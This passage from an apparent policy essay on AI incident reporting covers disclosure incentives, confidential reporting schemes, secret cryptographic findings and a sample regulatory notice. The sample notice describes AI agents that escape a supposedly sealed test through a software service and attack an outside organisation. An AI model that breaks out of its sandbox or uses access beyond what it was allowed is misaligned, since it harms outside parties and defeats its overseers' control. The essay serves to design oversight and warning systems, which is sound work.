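This is weak evidence that enforcement does no harm, though. Anthropic had told the State Department and the Philadelphia police about those incidents, and either could have made them public. It was also preparing to sell shares, which gave it a separate reason to be open about risks. The subpoenas came after these disclosures, and nobody outside the companies can count the reports they decided not to make. Anthropic evidently takes the probe seriously, since it warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic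 execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

A company that considers only its own costs will disclose an incident if:

cost of disclosing < chance that others find out × cost of being caught hiding it

Suppose disclosure costs $10 million in legal trouble, and being caught costs $40 million. The company should disclose if the chance of discovery is above 25%. It would disclose a break-in that the victim has a 60% chance of tracing. It would keep quiet about a near miss inside its own test environment that outsiders have a 5% chance of discovering. (These figures are also invented.)

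Companies therefore report less when a regulator punishes incidents, because disclosure exposes them to penalties, and more when it punishes concealment. The loss of reports is probably greatest for near misses, and a count of public announcements would not capture it. Subpoenas may also discourage engineers from writing candid analyses, which would leave less to share.

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the White House task force that demanded immediate disclosure of AI incidents. A company that complies has little reason to believe that the FTC won't use its report in the agency's investigation.

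### Protecting companies that report early

Pilots have a better arrangement. They can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which runs the system for the FAA and removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within 10 days, the FAA generally won't fine them or suspend their licence. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and a pilot with a recent violation can't rely on it.

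The United States also separates accident investigation from punishment. The National Transportation Safety Board can't fine anyone, and nobody may use its accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though lawyers can use the facts its investigators collect.

An AI agency could promise not to base a penalty on a report a company makes within, say, 72 hours, unless the company acted deliberately. The agency could still use evidence from other sources. In the invented example, the company would report the near miss if this promise reduced the cost of disclosure from $10 million to $1 million. A regulator using penalties alone would have to raise the cost of concealment from $40 million to more than $200 million to get the same result.

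This is harder to arrange for AI companies than for pilots. An agency can't hide one frontier developer among five the way NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands. A promise from one federal agency also wouldn't stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing, so Congress would probably have to pass a law to block those suits.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

In 2026 the US government and AI companies restricted one kind of finding. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that both companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA and the government's AI testing centre about their progress. These conversations began in the summer and stayed secret for months. The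 administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China could steal it, but it is unclear whether all the companies did.

On 2 December the NSA published a warning without saying what the companies had found. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes the accompanying guidance, which was mainly for national security systems and their contractors. The NSA told them to find and remove several encryption methods, including some widely used to secure websites and sign software, and to move to newer standards. Systems that couldn't change yet might use stronger versions of established methods as a stopgap. The NSA didn't say in the guidance that anyone had broken the old methods.

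So the government shared the fix and kept the failure secret. An engineer can replace an encryption method without knowing how to break it, and an attacker learns much less from the replacement than from the mathematics of breaking the original. Secrecy also matters more here than for most software flaws because the repair takes so long. Under a presidential order from June, federal agencies had until 2035 to finish changing their systems, so a 90-day embargo would be far too short.

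The restriction did have drawbacks. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published separate research on a possible attack on newer encryption, and it wasn't clear whether the warning referred to this. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger and that cryptocurrencies plunged. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) finally explained that the weaknesses were unrelated to its published research and did not affect the government's new standards. The agencies could have made both points clearly in the first warning without helping an attacker.

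Unlike website owners, other AI developers had to decide who could use their models and what to block, because those models might find similar weaknesses. They could learn what they needed from the joint statement, which describes restricted access, tighter security and new safeguards. The companies withheld their methods and exact discovery dates, but competitors didn't need these to protect their own models. The general warning would have helped them months earlier, though. Some may have received it privately, and the industry agreement seems to cover such a dangerous capability.

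Keeping a weakness secret also only delays others from finding it. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so others may well do the same. An agency that withholds a finding should therefore set a date to reconsider that decision.

This case is a poor precedent for withholding ordinary incident reports. A developer can close an open internet connection in an afternoon, and describing the connection would help an attacker very little. Secrecy makes the most sense when the details would help attackers and the repair will take years.

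### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026, GovAI made seven recommendations for state and EU reporting rules. Most would improve the reports governments receive, and only the last directly concerns passing lessons to other companies.

| Recommendation | Effect on intake | Effect on warnings to competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | More and earlier reports | None unless someone shares them |
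| Include training, testing and internal use | Covers escapes like those of 2026 | None unless someone shares them |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | Better evidence about causes | Indirect, if investigators publish or study several companies |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Victims can identify the developer | Little |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Investigators can reconstruct events | Recipients can search their own records |
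| Test legal protection for early, candid reports | More candid reports | Indirect |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share lessons | Shows whether the company made repairs | Direct |

The rule on keeping data could help competitors act on a warning, because a developer that deletes its logs after a week may have nothing to search, however good the warning is.

The first two recommendations are worth adopting even if they add to the agency's workload, because the agency can't share reports it doesn't receive. But if a legislature adopted the first six recommendations without the seventh, the agency would have a much better archive of reports and still no duty to warn anyone.

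The seventh would work as a relay only if the law named the official who decides whether a failure could affect other companies, set a deadline for that decision, and required a notice whenever the official decides that it could. The law should also state which information the official must remove from the notice. Otherwise a cautious lawyer could use the confidentiality rules to block almost any notice.

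### A model notice

An agency that had learned privately of the Hugging Face incident might have sent something like this:

> This notice is for all frontier developers and their testing contractors. It is marked amber, so share it only with staff and clients who need it. During a test that was supposed to be sealed, AI agents reached the internet through a service that supplies software, then attacked an outside organisation. Many were working on tasks that no model had solved. Search your test records from the past six months for outside connections, starting with unsolved tasks. Close any route you find, and stop a run as soon as an agent gets online. Within 14 days, tell us how many runs you searched, how many had connected to the internet and what you changed. We will publish only totals.

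If the sentence about the attack would identify the source, the agency could cut it, because the search would be the same without it. The advice about unsolved tasks might have had to wait for a second notice, since OpenAI published that finding weeks after its first announcement. Few agencies could require a reply, but the others could still ask for one, and a developer that refused would still have received the warning.
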